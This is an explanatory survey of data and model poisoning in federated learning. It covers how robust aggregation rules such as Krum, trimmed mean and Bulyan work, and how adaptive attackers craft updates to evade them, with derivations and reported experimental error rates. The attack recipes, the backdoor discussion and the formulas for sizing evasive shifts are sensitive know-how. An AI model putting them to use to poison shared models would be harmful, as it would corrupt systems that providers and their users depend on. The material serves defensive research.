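# Adaptive attacks on similarity-based robust aggregation against data poisoning

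## Poisoning, robust aggregation and the attacker who knows the rule

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the change to a central server, which combines the changes and applies the result to the shared model. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) names three deployments: next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, speech recognition in Apple's Siri, and credit-risk prediction at WeBank. Because the data never leaves the clients, the server cannot check what a client trained on, or whether it trained at all. A malicious client can therefore damage the model or plant a hidden behaviour in it, which researchers call poisoning.

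Robust aggregation is a family of server-side defences that compare clients' contributions with one another or with a trusted reference, usually by distance or angle, and discard or down-weight those that look wrong. An attacker who knows the test can search for a contribution that passes it and still does harm. Much of the research consists of proposed rules and attacks built to get past them.

### One round of training

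Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, break a round into three steps. The server sends the current model, a list $w$ of $d$ numbers, to the clients. Each client then runs stochastic gradient descent from that starting point: it takes a small random batch of its own data, computes how each parameter should move to lower the error on that batch, takes a short step that way, and may repeat. Finally the clients return their updates $g_1,\dots,g_n$ and the server combines them with an aggregation rule $A$:

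$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \eta\,A(g_1,\dots,g_n)$$

Here $\eta$ is the server's step size, and an update is the client's new parameters minus the ones it received. (If clients send gradients instead, the plus becomes a minus.) When the clients are phones, the server picks a small fraction of a very large population each round. Banks or hospitals number at most about a hundred, and all of them take part in every round. Below, $n$ is the number of clients whose updates reach the server, and $f$ is the number of those clients that the attacker controls.

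### What the attacker changes, and what it wants

In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the training data on the clients it controls. The classic case is label flipping. With $L$ classes numbered from 0, the attacker relabels every example of class $l$ as $L-l-1$, so in handwritten digits a 0 becomes a 9 and a 1 becomes an 8. The client's software then trains normally on the mislabeled data, which produces a harmful update. In model poisoning, the attacker skips training or overrides its result, and writes the $d$ numbers of the update directly.

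A model poisoner has a much wider choice of updates than a data poisoner. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function $\max(x,y)$, whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. No choice of data can produce a gradient of 50 for this function, but a model poisoner can send 50 directly. However, a data poisoner doesn't need access to the software on the device and can therefore reach more devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic share of malicious clients in a large deployment at up to 0.1% for data poisoning and up to 0.01% for model poisoning.

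Attackers also differ in aim. An untargeted attack lowers accuracy on all inputs, while a backdoor changes the model's behaviour only on inputs that carry the attacker's trigger. For example, a backdoored vision system in a car might read a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign has a particular sticker on it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) observe in *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of the field, that model poisoning is mostly untargeted, while backdoors usually start from poisoned data. Many backdoor attacks are hybrids in which the attacker trains on poisoned data and then also edits the update. In a hybrid attack called model replacement, the attacker multiplies its update by $n/\eta$. A server that averages updates divides by $n$ and multiplies by $\eta$, which cancels the attacker's scaling, so the attacker's original update is added to the shared model at full strength.

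### Mean, median and trimmed mean

Model replacement works because the default aggregation rule is the mean, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i$, and a single client can set the mean to anything. If the attacker wants the result $v$ and knows the sum $S$ of the other updates, it sends $nv - S$.

The two simplest robust rules treat each of the $d$ coordinates separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the $n$ values, or the average of the middle two when $n$ is even. The trimmed mean drops the $\beta$ largest and the $\beta$ smallest values and averages the remaining $n-2\beta$. The server has to set $\beta$ to at least $f$, so it needs an upper bound on the number of attackers in advance.

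In a one-coordinate example with five clients, four honest clients send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, and a malicious one sends 100. The mean is $104/5 = 20.8$. The median is 1.0, which is also the average of the honest values. The trimmed mean with $\beta = 1$ drops 0.9 and 100 and gives about 1.03.

The last figure, 1.03, is slightly wrong, and the attacker could have produced it with any value from 1.1 upwards, not just 100. Any value from 0.9 downwards gives about 0.97, and values between 0.9 and 1.1 let the attacker choose any result between 0.97 and 1.03. The median held at exactly 1.0 only because two honest clients happened to submit that value. If the honest values had been 0.90, 0.98, 1.02 and 1.10, the attacker could have put the median anywhere from 0.98 to 1.02. A robust rule limits the harm an attacker can do but does not eliminate it.

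Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, proved that no rule can do better than this in kind. (The literature borrows "Byzantine" from distributed computing, where it describes a machine that may fail in any way at all, malice included.) Suppose each client holds $s$ data points and all the points come from one distribution. For strongly convex problems, the well-behaved case in which the loss is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, the error in the learned parameters is at least of the order of

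$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{ns}}$$

up to logarithmic factors. The second term is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as clients join. The first is the attackers' contribution, in proportion to their share, and recruiting more clients does nothing to it if the share stays the same. The trimmed mean reaches this bound, and so does the median when each client has enough data.

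Fang and colleagues caution against relying too heavily on such a theorem because its notation hides constants, so the same guarantee covers an error of $1/\sqrt{s}$ and one a hundred times as large. They also point out that training repeats the aggregation many times, so an attacker who pushes the model a little in the wrong direction each round can build up a large deviation.

### Distance and angle

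Rules that judge whole updates rather than single coordinates need a way to compare two vectors $u$ and $v$. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between their end points:

$$\|u-v\| = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k (u_k-v_k)^2}$$

Cosine similarity looks only at the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_k u_k v_k}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for a right angle and $-1$ for opposite directions, whatever their lengths.

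Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can each miss attacks that the other would reveal. Suppose one honest client sends the update $(1, 0)$ and another sends $(1, 1.2)$. These updates are 1.2 apart, with a cosine of about 0.64. An attacker's update of $(-0.1, 0)$ is only 1.1 from the first client's, closer than the second honest client's, even though it points in the opposite direction. An attacker's update of $(10, 0)$ has a cosine of 1 with the first client's but would still dominate an average.

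Defences use these measures to look for three signs of an attack. The first is an update that lies too far from the others. Krum guards against this by keeping only the most typical update. The second is a group of updates that are too similar, which FoolsGold treats as a sign of sybils, multiple identities controlled by one attacker. The third is an update that points away from a reference the server trusts, which FLTrust checks for.

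The quality of the reference matters. *Manipulating the Byzantine*, by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, describes adaptive federated averaging, a rule that has no independent reference. The server computes a weighted average of the updates it receives, measures each update's cosine similarity to that average, and discards those outside a range set from the mean, median and standard deviation of the similarities. The server therefore judges the attackers' updates against an average that includes them. Rules that compare clients' updates with one another also depend on how many clients are honest. In *Automatic Adversarial Adaption for Stealthy Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, Krauß, König and colleagues note that filters of this type assume that more than half of the contributions are honest.

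### When honest clients disagree

Robust aggregation is easier when honest updates resemble one another. In federated learning they often do not, because clients' data differ: people type different things, and hospitals see different patients. If we change the honest values in the earlier example to $-3$, 0, 2 and 5, their average is still 1.0, but one attacker can now move the trimmed mean with $\beta = 1$ anywhere from about $-0.33$ to 2.33. Both this interval and the spread of the honest values are forty times as wide as before. At the lower end of the interval, the model moves in the wrong direction.

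The server cannot solve this by being stricter. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) explain that a client whose update looks "weird" may be an attacker or the only source of a rare kind of data, and the server cannot tell which from the update alone. They also show that robust rules can fail with no attacker present. For example, if half the clients (give or take one) hold $+1$ and the rest hold $-1$, the true average is close to 0, but the median is $+1$ or $-1$, which misrepresents nearly half of them.

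They built an attack that exploits this weakness. In the mimic attack, every malicious client copies the same honest client's update in every round. The copies are identical to honest updates, so no test of a single update can detect them. The attack does damage by over-counting one client's data at the expense of the rest. The table gives their test accuracies, in per cent, on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The first two columns are from an experiment with 20 clients and no attacker, and the other three are from one with 25 clients, five of them malicious. The two experiments are not comparable because the heterogeneous data in the first also had some digits much rarer than others.

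| Aggregation rule | No attacker, same distribution | No attacker, heterogeneous | Mimic, same distribution | Mimic, heterogeneous | Mimic, heterogeneous, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.79 | 98.75 | 93.20 | 92.73 | 92.67 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72 | 80.36 | 90.80 | 64.27 | 78.60 |
| Geometric median | 98.62 | 82.60 | 92.92 | 78.93 | 91.17 |
| Krum | 97.95 | 89.90 | 90.36 | 37.33 | 53.15 |
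| Centred clipping | 98.78 | 98.78 | 93.16 | 91.53 | 92.56 |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Centred clipping starts from a guess at the average and shortens any update that lies more than a set distance from it. Under the mimic attack on heterogeneous data, the undefended mean beat every robust rule. This is little reason to prefer the mean, since a different attacker could ruin it with one large number, but it shows how much a rule can lose by favouring typical clients.

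Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing as a remedy. The server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups (pairs, in the table) and passes the group averages to the robust rule. Averages of pairs differ from one another less than single updates do, but one malicious client spoils its whole group, so with pairs the malicious share can double. The last column shows a clear gain, though a large loss remains for Krum and the coordinate-wise median.

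*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) gives a one-parameter version of the proof that some loss must remain. In it, $n-f$ clients report 0 and $f$ clients report 1. If the clients at 1 are the attackers, the honest clients agree and the right answer is 0. If the attackers are instead $f$ of the clients at 0, the honest clients are the other $n-2f$ at 0 and the $f$ at 1, and their average is $f/(n-f)$. The server receives the same reports in both cases, so if it gives the right answer in the first, it is off by $f/(n-f)$ in the second. With two attackers among ten clients, that error is 0.25.

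Karimireddy and colleagues prove a more general bound. Let $\zeta^2$ be a limit on the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average. Then for any algorithm there are problems on which the squared length of the final gradient, which would be zero at the optimum, stays at least of the order of $(f/n)\,\zeta^2$, however long training runs. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) states that no meaningful guarantee is possible without some limit on heterogeneity among the honest clients. An exception arises when the model is large enough to fit every honest client's data at once. The honest gradients then all shrink towards zero as training proceeds, so the differences between them fade and late attacks stand out. Karimireddy and colleagues show that training can then reach the true optimum, provided these differences, measured against the size of the average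 honest gradient, stay below a limit that tightens as the attackers' share grows.

### The adaptive attacker

An adaptive attacker designs its contribution around the defence. Shejwalkar and colleagues write the untargeted version as an optimisation problem. Let the $f$ malicious clients all send the same update $g'$, and let $\bar g$ be the average of the honest updates available to the attacker. The attacker then looks for

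$$\max_{g'}\ \big\|\,\bar g - A(g',\dots,g',\,g_{f+1},\dots,g_n)\,\big\|$$

The attacker's objective needs no separate evasion constraint because it already includes the aggregation rule $A$. If the server discards $g'$, the attacker gains almost nothing.

To solve the problem exactly, the attacker needs to know $A$ and the honest updates. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr classify attackers by which of these they know. The strongest knows both. Few real attackers would, but a service provider can use this case to test its rule against the worst case. A weaker attacker knows the rule but sees only the clients it controls, so it estimates the honest updates by training on those clients' clean data. A third knows the honest updates but not the rule, and the weakest knows neither. An attacker could plausibly know the rule, since a provider may publish it to win users' trust, as Fang and colleagues note.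 They also found that updates built against one rule worked against others to varying degrees, so an attacker who only guesses the rule can still do damage.

A description of the attacker also states whether it controls its clients' data or their updates, whether it acts once before training or again in every round, and how many clients it controls. Research papers commonly assume it controls 20% of clients or more. Shejwalkar and colleagues think this is unrealistic for large deployments, because a quarter of Gboard's roughly one billion installations would be 250 million phones. They think only two kinds of untargeted attacker matter in production. One poisons data once, before training, without seeing the model. The other has broken into a few devices, reads the model whenever the server selects one of them, and rewrites updates as training goes on.

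None of this amounts to a shared standard. Krauß and colleagues find no agreed definition of "adaptive" in the literature on filtering defences, and some papers that test against adaptive attackers never specify what those attackers can do. The most common recipe, for backdoors, has the malicious client train on a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\text{Loss} = \alpha\,\text{Loss}_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\,\text{Loss}_{\text{evasion}}$$

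The first term rewards accuracy on clean and triggered inputs, and the second rewards closeness to honest values on whatever the server measures. The attacker must fix $\alpha$ by hand before training, with no guarantee that the value is a good one. The attack also targets one fixed value of one measure, although a server will usually accept a range and may check several measures together. A defence may therefore survive this attack only because the attack was badly tuned. Krauß and colleagues propose an optimiser that adjusts the loss weights during training and handles several ranges at once.

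### Measuring harm

Researchers usually measure untargeted attacks by accuracy or error rate on test data, and report the drop in accuracy from a run without attackers. For a backdoor, they need both the accuracy on ordinary inputs, which the attacker wants to keep high so that nobody notices, and the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants.

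The baseline for measuring a drop in accuracy has to be chosen carefully, because the defence may itself lower accuracy even without an attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Shejwalkar and colleagues trained with 1,000 clients on heterogeneous data and got 86.6% with the plain mean, 84.2% with the coordinate-wise median and 46.9% with Krum. A drop measured from Krum's own figure would leave out the almost forty points already lost by using Krum instead of the mean. Outside the laboratory there may be no baseline at all. If an attacker holds a model at 80% when it could have reached 85%, the provider has no unattacked model to compare it with and may assume that 80% is the best the task allows.

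## Krum and the update that looks most typical

Krum, which lowered accuracy by almost forty points in that CIFAR-10 comparison, was an early aggregation rule with a proof that training could succeed despite malicious clients. Each round, it applies the single update closest to its neighbours and discards the rest. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) introduced the rule in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* and named it after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine empire.

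### How Krum chooses

A simpler rule would pick the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues show that this rule withstands one attacker but not two. Suppose five honest clients send the one-parameter updates 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. One malicious client sends 100, and another sends 17.5, which is the average of all seven updates, including itself. The average of a set of values has the smallest total squared distance to them, so the server picks 17.5. Its total is about 8,168, compared with about 10,005 for 1.3, the honest update with the smallest total.

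The server could instead examine every group of $n-f$ updates and keep the one whose updates are closest together. This is much harder to fool, but the number of groups grows very quickly with the number of clients. In *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) calculated that 57 clients, 27 of them malicious, form about $1.4\times10^{16}$ such groups. A server that checked a billion groups a second would need more than five months for one round.

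Krum keeps the idea of a tight group but looks only at each update's own neighbourhood:

1. For each update $g_i$, compute the squared Euclidean distance to every other update.
2. Add up the $n-f-2$ smallest of these distances. The sum is the update's score.
3. Output the update with the lowest score. If several tie, take the client with the lowest number.

In the example, $n-f-2$ is 3. Krum selects 1.1, which has the lowest score, $0.01+0.04+0.04=0.09$. The value 17.5 scores about 797 because its three nearest neighbours are honest values more than 16 away. The value 100 doesn't affect any honest score because it is never among an honest client's three nearest neighbours. The computation per round grows roughly with $n^2d$, which is manageable for a server when $n$ is modest.

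### What the original proof guarantees

The number $n-f-2$ comes from the proof. Each update has $n-1$ others, so its score leaves out the $f+1$ farthest from it. At most $f$ clients are malicious, so an honest update's score always leaves out at least one other honest update, and any malicious update it includes must be at least as close as that one. Attackers therefore cannot push an honest score above a limit set by the distances between honest updates. Krum selects a malicious update only if its score is no higher than any honest score, so it must also lie fairly close to honest updates.

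Blanchard and colleagues turn this into a theorem for clients that send gradients. They assume that the honest gradients are independent draws from one distribution, whose average is the true gradient $g$. Let $\sigma$ be the typical spread of a single parameter around that average, so that an honest gradient misses $g$ by about $\sqrt d\,\sigma$ in total. If $n > 2f+2$ and

$$\eta\,\sqrt d\,\sigma < \|g\|, \qquad \eta=\sqrt{2\left(n-f+\frac{f(n-f-2)+f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\right)}$$

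then the expected output of Krum lies within $\eta\sqrt d\,\sigma$ of $g$. It therefore points less than a right angle away from the true gradient, and on average a small enough step lowers the loss.

With 100 clients and 20 attackers, $\eta$ is about 36, so this condition requires the true gradient to be 36 times as long as the typical error in one client's gradient. Clients can reduce their error by averaging over more examples, but the error falls only with the square root of the batch size, so a 36-fold reduction takes about 1,300 times as many examples.

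The condition must also fail eventually, because the true gradient shrinks as training approaches an optimum while the sampling noise remains. Blanchard and colleagues therefore interpret their convergence result as a guarantee that training reaches an "almost flat" region, where the gradient's norm is at most $\eta\sqrt d\,\sigma$. Inside that region, attackers can use the noise to bias the server's choice. The theorem does not cover heterogeneous data, since it assumes a single distribution.

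### Multi-Krum

Krum keeps one client's update and wastes the work of the rest. Blanchard and colleagues suggested running it repeatedly, removing the selected update each time, and averaging the $m$ selected updates. They sketched a proof for this version, which requires $n-m > 2f+2$ and a large enough $n$. They also mentioned a version that takes less computation, which computes the scores once and averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores, but they left its proof open. Researchers now usually call this second version Multi-Krum.

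Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, report that practitioners clearly prefer Multi-Krum to Krum, and give what they call the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. However, *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had already proved a related property for a slightly adapted Multi-Krum that tolerates any $f$ below $n/2$.

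What the 2026 work adds is a single number for comparing rules. For a set $H$ of $n-f$ honest updates with average $\bar g_H$, it is the worst case, over all possible inputs, of

$$\frac{\|A(g_1,\dots,g_n)-\bar g_H\|^2}{\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in H}\|g_i-\bar g_H\|^2}$$

The ratio divides the squared error of the aggregation rule by the spread of the honest updates. No rule can get it below $f/(n-2f)$, which is 0.33 for 100 clients and 20 attackers. For Krum, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proved an upper limit of 8.0 in this setting. Bareilles and colleagues lower this limit to 7.77 and show that the true value is at least 1.58. For Multi-Krum with $m=n-f$, their formulas give a range of 1.33 to 4.43.

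These ranges overlap, so they do not show which rule has the better worst case with 20 attackers in 100. The practical preference for Multi-Krum is based on experiments, and Bareilles and colleagues list several in which it was more robust and faster to train.

### One parameter in a million

All these guarantees concern the total distance between vectors, so they still allow a very large error in one parameter. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault built an attack that exploits this. Honest updates differ from one another a little in every parameter, and over many parameters these differences add up to a long distance. An attacker can submit an update that differs by the same distance in a single parameter.

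Take a model with $d=1{,}000{,}000$ parameters, and let honest clients' values for each parameter vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 0.01. Two honest updates then lie about

$$\sqrt{2d\sigma^2}=\sqrt{2\times 10^6\times 0.01^2}\approx 14.1$$

apart. The attacker sends the honest mean, with $\gamma$ added to one parameter. Its distance from a typical honest update is

$$\sqrt{d\sigma^2+\gamma^2}=\sqrt{100+\gamma^2}$$

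which also equals 14.1 when $\gamma = 10$. The attacker can thus shift one parameter by 10, a thousand standard deviations, and be no farther from the honest clients than they are from each other. In general the attacker can add about $\sigma\sqrt d$, so larger models give it more room.

Krum is even more vulnerable when several attackers send identical copies, because the distance between copies is zero. With 27 attackers among 57 clients, Krum counts 28 neighbours when scoring each update. Each malicious update has 26 identical copies, so its score includes only two nonzero distances, while an honest update's score includes 28. In the million-parameter example, the attackers could then shift their chosen parameter by almost 52 and Krum would still select their update.

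The shift of 10 is well within the limits that Bareilles and colleagues prove. The honest spread in the example is $d\sigma^2=100$, so with 100 clients and 20 attackers the limit of 7.77 permits a squared error of 777. Krum's output may therefore lie about 28 away from the honest average, and that whole error can fall on one parameter. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) uses a stricter standard of resilience that applies to each dimension separately. No rule that returns one of the submitted updates unchanged, as Krum does, can meet it.

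Using a different measure of distance does not solve the problem. If the server judges updates by the largest difference in any one parameter, the attacker can shift every parameter by a small amount instead. The attacker also does not need to see the honest updates, since it can estimate their mean by training on its own clean data.

El Mhamdi and colleagues tested the attack on a small MNIST network with about 80,000 parameters, 30 honest clients and 27 malicious ones. The attack lasted only the first 50 rounds, but the model trained with Krum had still not recovered 950 rounds later. On CIFAR-10, with 21 honest clients and 18 malicious ones attacking throughout, they report a 33% drop in accuracy for Krum. The rule that keeps the tightest group, tested with five attackers among 11 clients, preserved its accuracy on both datasets, but failed on CIFAR-10 when they raised the initial learning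 rate from 0.1 to 0.5. All these tests used extreme shares of attackers, close to the most that each rule can tolerate. The results don't contradict Krum's convergence theorem, because a model can settle in a flat region and still be useless.

### Bulyan

El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed Bulyan as the remedy. It wraps around another robust rule, such as Krum, and adds a check on every single parameter:

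1. Run Krum on the received updates, move the winner into a selection set, and repeat on the remaining updates until the set holds $n-2f$.
2. For each parameter separately, find the median of the $n-2f$ selected values.
3. Average the $n-4f$ values closest to that median, and use the result for that parameter.

Bulyan requires $n\ge 4f+3$, so the selection set contains at least $2f+3$ updates, of which at most $f$ are malicious. Honest values therefore lie on both sides of any value that enters the final average. An update with one enormous parameter may still pass the first step, but the third step discards that parameter's value.

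The proof shows that, in each parameter, the expected gap between Bulyan's output and any honest client's value is at most on the order of the total honest spread divided by $\sqrt d$. In the million-parameter example this is $10/1000=0.01$, so the shift an attacker can cause in one parameter falls from a thousand standard deviations to the order of one. The attacker can still shift every parameter by that much at once, which the later attack Little Is Enough exploits.

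With 30 honest clients and nine malicious ones, Bulyan matched the average of the honest updates on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Krum failed on MNIST at an initial learning rate of 1, and at 0.2 it withstood the attack but trained much more slowly.

Bulyan tolerates just under a quarter of clients being malicious, while Krum tolerates just under half. In this experiment, Bulyan selected 21 of the 39 updates and averaged only three values for each parameter, so its output was noisier than a plain mean. El Mhamdi and colleagues found that this slowed training even without an attack when clients used very small batches, but the slowdown became small at 24 images per batch on MNIST and 36 on CIFAR-10. The amount of computation stays on the order of $n^2d$ if the server stores and reuses the distances between updates.

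### Pushing every parameter backwards

The one-parameter attack uses a blind spot of distance in general. Fang and colleagues instead optimised their updates against particular rules, and chose the direction of the damage as well as its size. For each parameter $k$, let $s_k$ be $+1$ if the shared model's value would rise this round without an attack, and $-1$ if it would fall. The attacker then maximises

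$$\sum_{k=1}^{d} s_k\,\big(w_k^{\text{clean}}-w_k^{\text{attacked}}\big)$$

where $w^{\text{clean}}$ is the model the server would have computed without the attack and $w^{\text{attacked}}$ is the one it does compute. Fang and colleagues call this the directed-deviation goal.

They also tried maximising the size of the deviation regardless of direction. For logistic regression on MNIST, this undirected attack gave an error of 0.87 against Krum, compared with 0.80 for the directed attack. It was much weaker than the directed attack against the trimmed mean (0.10 compared with 0.52) and the median (0.12 compared with 0.29). Direction matters a lot when the rule limits the attacker to a small deviation each round.

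**The crafted update.** Krum outputs one client's update, so the attacker needs to get a single harmful update chosen. Searching over all possible updates is too hard, and Fang and colleagues restrict the search to models of the form

$$w' = w-\lambda s$$

where $w$ is the model the client received and $s$ is the vector of signs. The malicious update is therefore $-\lambda s$, which moves every parameter by the same amount $\lambda$ in the wrong direction. Only $\lambda$ remains to be found, and the attacker wants the largest value that Krum will still select.

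The other $f-1$ malicious clients send updates very close to the crafted one, so they count as near neighbours and lower its score. With 100 clients and 20 attackers, Krum adds up the distances to an update's 78 nearest neighbours. For the crafted update, 19 of these distances are almost zero, so nearly all of its score comes from the 59 distances to honest updates. The attacker treats the supporting updates as exact copies when solving for $\lambda$, but places them at random within a distance of 0.01 of the crafted update before sending them, since exact copies would be easy to detect.

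**The upper bound.** If Krum selects the crafted update, its score is no higher than the lowest honest score. That score includes $n-2f-1$ honest neighbours, and by the triangle inequality each of them lies at least $\lambda\sqrt d$ minus its own length away. Solving for $\lambda$ gives

$$\lambda\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\min_i Q_i}{(n-2f-1)\,d}}\;+\;\frac{\max_i\|g_i\|}{\sqrt d}$$

where $i$ runs over the honest clients and $Q_i$ is the sum of squared distances from $g_i$ to its $n-f-2$ nearest honest updates.

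The attacker first sets $\lambda$ to this upper bound and runs Krum on the resulting updates. If Krum picks an honest client's update, the attacker halves $\lambda$ and tries again, until Krum picks the crafted update or $\lambda$ falls below 0.00001. In the million-parameter example, with 20 attackers among 100 clients and honest updates that are almost entirely noise, the bound is about 0.026. Krum would narrowly reject 0.013 and accept 0.0066, where the search would stop. The largest value Krum would accept is about 0.0128, so the search can miss almost half of the possible damage.

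**Partial knowledge.** An attacker who cannot see the honest updates first trains its $f$ clients normally, averages their updates, and uses the signs of that average to estimate $s$. It then treats these $f$ clean updates as the honest population and looks for the largest $\lambda$ at which Krum would select the crafted update over them. If no value works, it adds copies of the crafted update one at a time until some value does. Finally, it sends the crafted update with $f-1$ supporters as before.

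The trimmed mean and the median require a different attack, since the attacker can treat each parameter separately. All $f$ attackers send values below the lowest honest value if the parameter would otherwise rise, and above the highest if it would otherwise fall. Fang and colleagues state that this is the optimal solution of the directed-deviation problem for the trimmed mean, and they also use it against the median. They keep the malicious values fairly close to the honest range to avoid detection, although the exact distance does not affect the result.

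As in the earlier five-client example, the trimmed mean is biased because it drops honest values at the opposite end from the attackers' values. With 100 clients, $\beta=20$ and 20 attackers sending low values, it drops the 20 highest honest values. If the honest values follow a normal distribution, the average of the remaining 60 is about 0.4 standard deviations too low. The median shifts down by about 0.3 standard deviations, because it now falls between the 30th and 31st lowest of the 80 honest values instead of in their middle.

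With partial knowledge, the attacker estimates each parameter's mean and standard deviation from its own clients and sends values three to four standard deviations from the mean on the chosen side. It may guess some directions wrong. In an experiment against the trimmed mean with a neural network on MNIST, the attackers estimated 72% of the directions correctly with 50 clients and 76% with 100.

### What the attacks did in 2019

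Fang and colleagues trained with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious in every round, on moderately heterogeneous data. The table gives the error rates of a neural network on MNIST after 2,000 rounds, averaged over 50 runs. In the random-noise attack, malicious clients draw each parameter from a normal distribution fitted to the clients' ordinary values.

| Attack | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
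| No attack | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Random noise | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Label flipping | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Fang attack, partial knowledge | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Fang attack, full knowledge | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.32 |

Krum appeared to withstand the two simple attacks but failed badly against the adaptive one. The adaptive attack worked almost as well when the attacker could not see the honest updates. Optimised data poisoning, which Fang and colleagues tested separately on a smaller task, did little harm to the robust rules.

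Fang and colleagues suggest that Krum did worst because it uses a single client's update, while the trimmed mean and the median combine many. When Krum selects the crafted update, honest clients contribute nothing to that round's step. Under the other two rules, the attacker only shifts a result that still consists of honest clients' values.

The ranking held on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, where an attacker with full knowledge raised Krum's error from 0.16 to 0.91, about the same as random guessing among ten classes. On CH-MNIST, a set of tissue images in eight classes, the same attacker also greatly increased the other rules' errors, from 0.17 to 0.69 for the trimmed mean and from 0.17 to 0.63 for the median, while Krum's rose from 0.29 to 0.81. The updates built for Krum also raised Bulyan's error for logistic regression on MNIST from 0.14 to 0.36 with partial knowledge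 and 0.38 with full knowledge.

Keeping the best model seen during training, instead of the last one, helped only a little. In the MNIST experiment, Krum's error was still 0.69 when the attacker had partial knowledge. A server also could not detect the attack by watching for a sudden jump in training error, because training error kept falling during the attack.

These figures come from early experiments on small models, in which a fifth of the clients were malicious and Multi-Krum was not tested. Fang and colleagues found that the attacks became effective only when more than roughly 10 to 15% of clients were malicious, far above the shares that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for large deployments.

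### Checking updates on held-out data

Fang and colleagues also tested two defences that judge an update by its effect instead of its distance from others. Both require a small validation set on the server, which had 100 examples in their experiment. For each client, the server computes the aggregated model once with that client's update and once without it. Error-rate-based rejection (ERR) removes the $f$ clients whose inclusion raises the validation error most. Loss-function-based rejection (LFR) uses the validation loss instead, which also reflects changes in the model's confidence. A combined version removes every client that either test rejects. The server then applies its usual aggregation rule to the rest.

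With no attack, none of the three defences changed the error of logistic regression on MNIST, which stayed at 0.14 with Krum, 0.12 with the trimmed mean and 0.13 with the median. The next table gives the error rates under attacks with partial knowledge. The second column names the rule the attacker targeted, which was not always the rule the server used.

| Server's rule | Attack built for | No defence | ERR | LFR | Both |
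|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Krum | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Krum | Trimmed mean | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Trimmed mean | Krum | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Trimmed mean | Trimmed mean | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Median | Krum | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Median | Trimmed mean | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

LFR eliminated the effect of the trimmed-mean attack on both the trimmed mean and the median. It did much less for Krum against the attack built for Krum, where even the combined defence left an error of 0.48. The supporting clients are probably the reason. If the server leaves out the crafted update, Krum can pick one of the 19 supporters beside it, which produces almost the same model. Removing any one attacker therefore seems to make no difference, which leaves the test with little evidence for identifying attackers.

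The defences sometimes increased error. Under the attack built for Krum, all three raised the error of the trimmed mean and the median by 0.02 to 0.04. Fang and colleagues attribute such increases to the defences removing honest clients.

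## Trimmed mean, Bulyan and small shifts inside the honest spread

Bulyan limits the shift an attacker can cause in any one parameter to roughly the spread of the honest values. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that shifts of this size can ruin a model if the attacker makes them in every parameter in every round. They argue that the designers of earlier attacks and defences all assumed that serious harm requires a large change to at least one parameter.

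To find out how large a shift has to be to lower accuracy, they trained small networks with no defence and moved every client's value for every parameter by a fixed number of standard deviations. The table gives the best test accuracy reached, in per cent.

| Shift, in standard deviations | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.1 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 77.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.6 | 28.4 | 20.9 | 17.5 |

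CIFAR-10 suffers more because it is a harder task. Honest clients disagree more about it, so one standard deviation is a larger step.

### Choosing the size of the shift

The attacker first lets its $f$ clients train normally. For each parameter $k$, it computes the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of their values, as an estimate of the honest population. Every malicious client then sends

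$$\mu_k + z\,\sigma_k$$

The attack uses the same $z$ for all parameters. Unlike the attacks of Fang and colleagues, it does not require the attacker to work out which way each parameter is moving.

Baruch and colleagues derived $z$ for the version of the trimmed mean that forms Bulyan's last step, which averages the values closest to the median. An attacker whose value is the median will control much of that average. For this, a majority of all values must lie at or beyond the malicious one. The attacker supplies $f$ of them, so it needs $s$ honest clients to lie farther out:

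$$s=\left\lfloor \tfrac{n}{2}+1\right\rfloor-f,\qquad \Phi(z)=\frac{n-s}{n}$$

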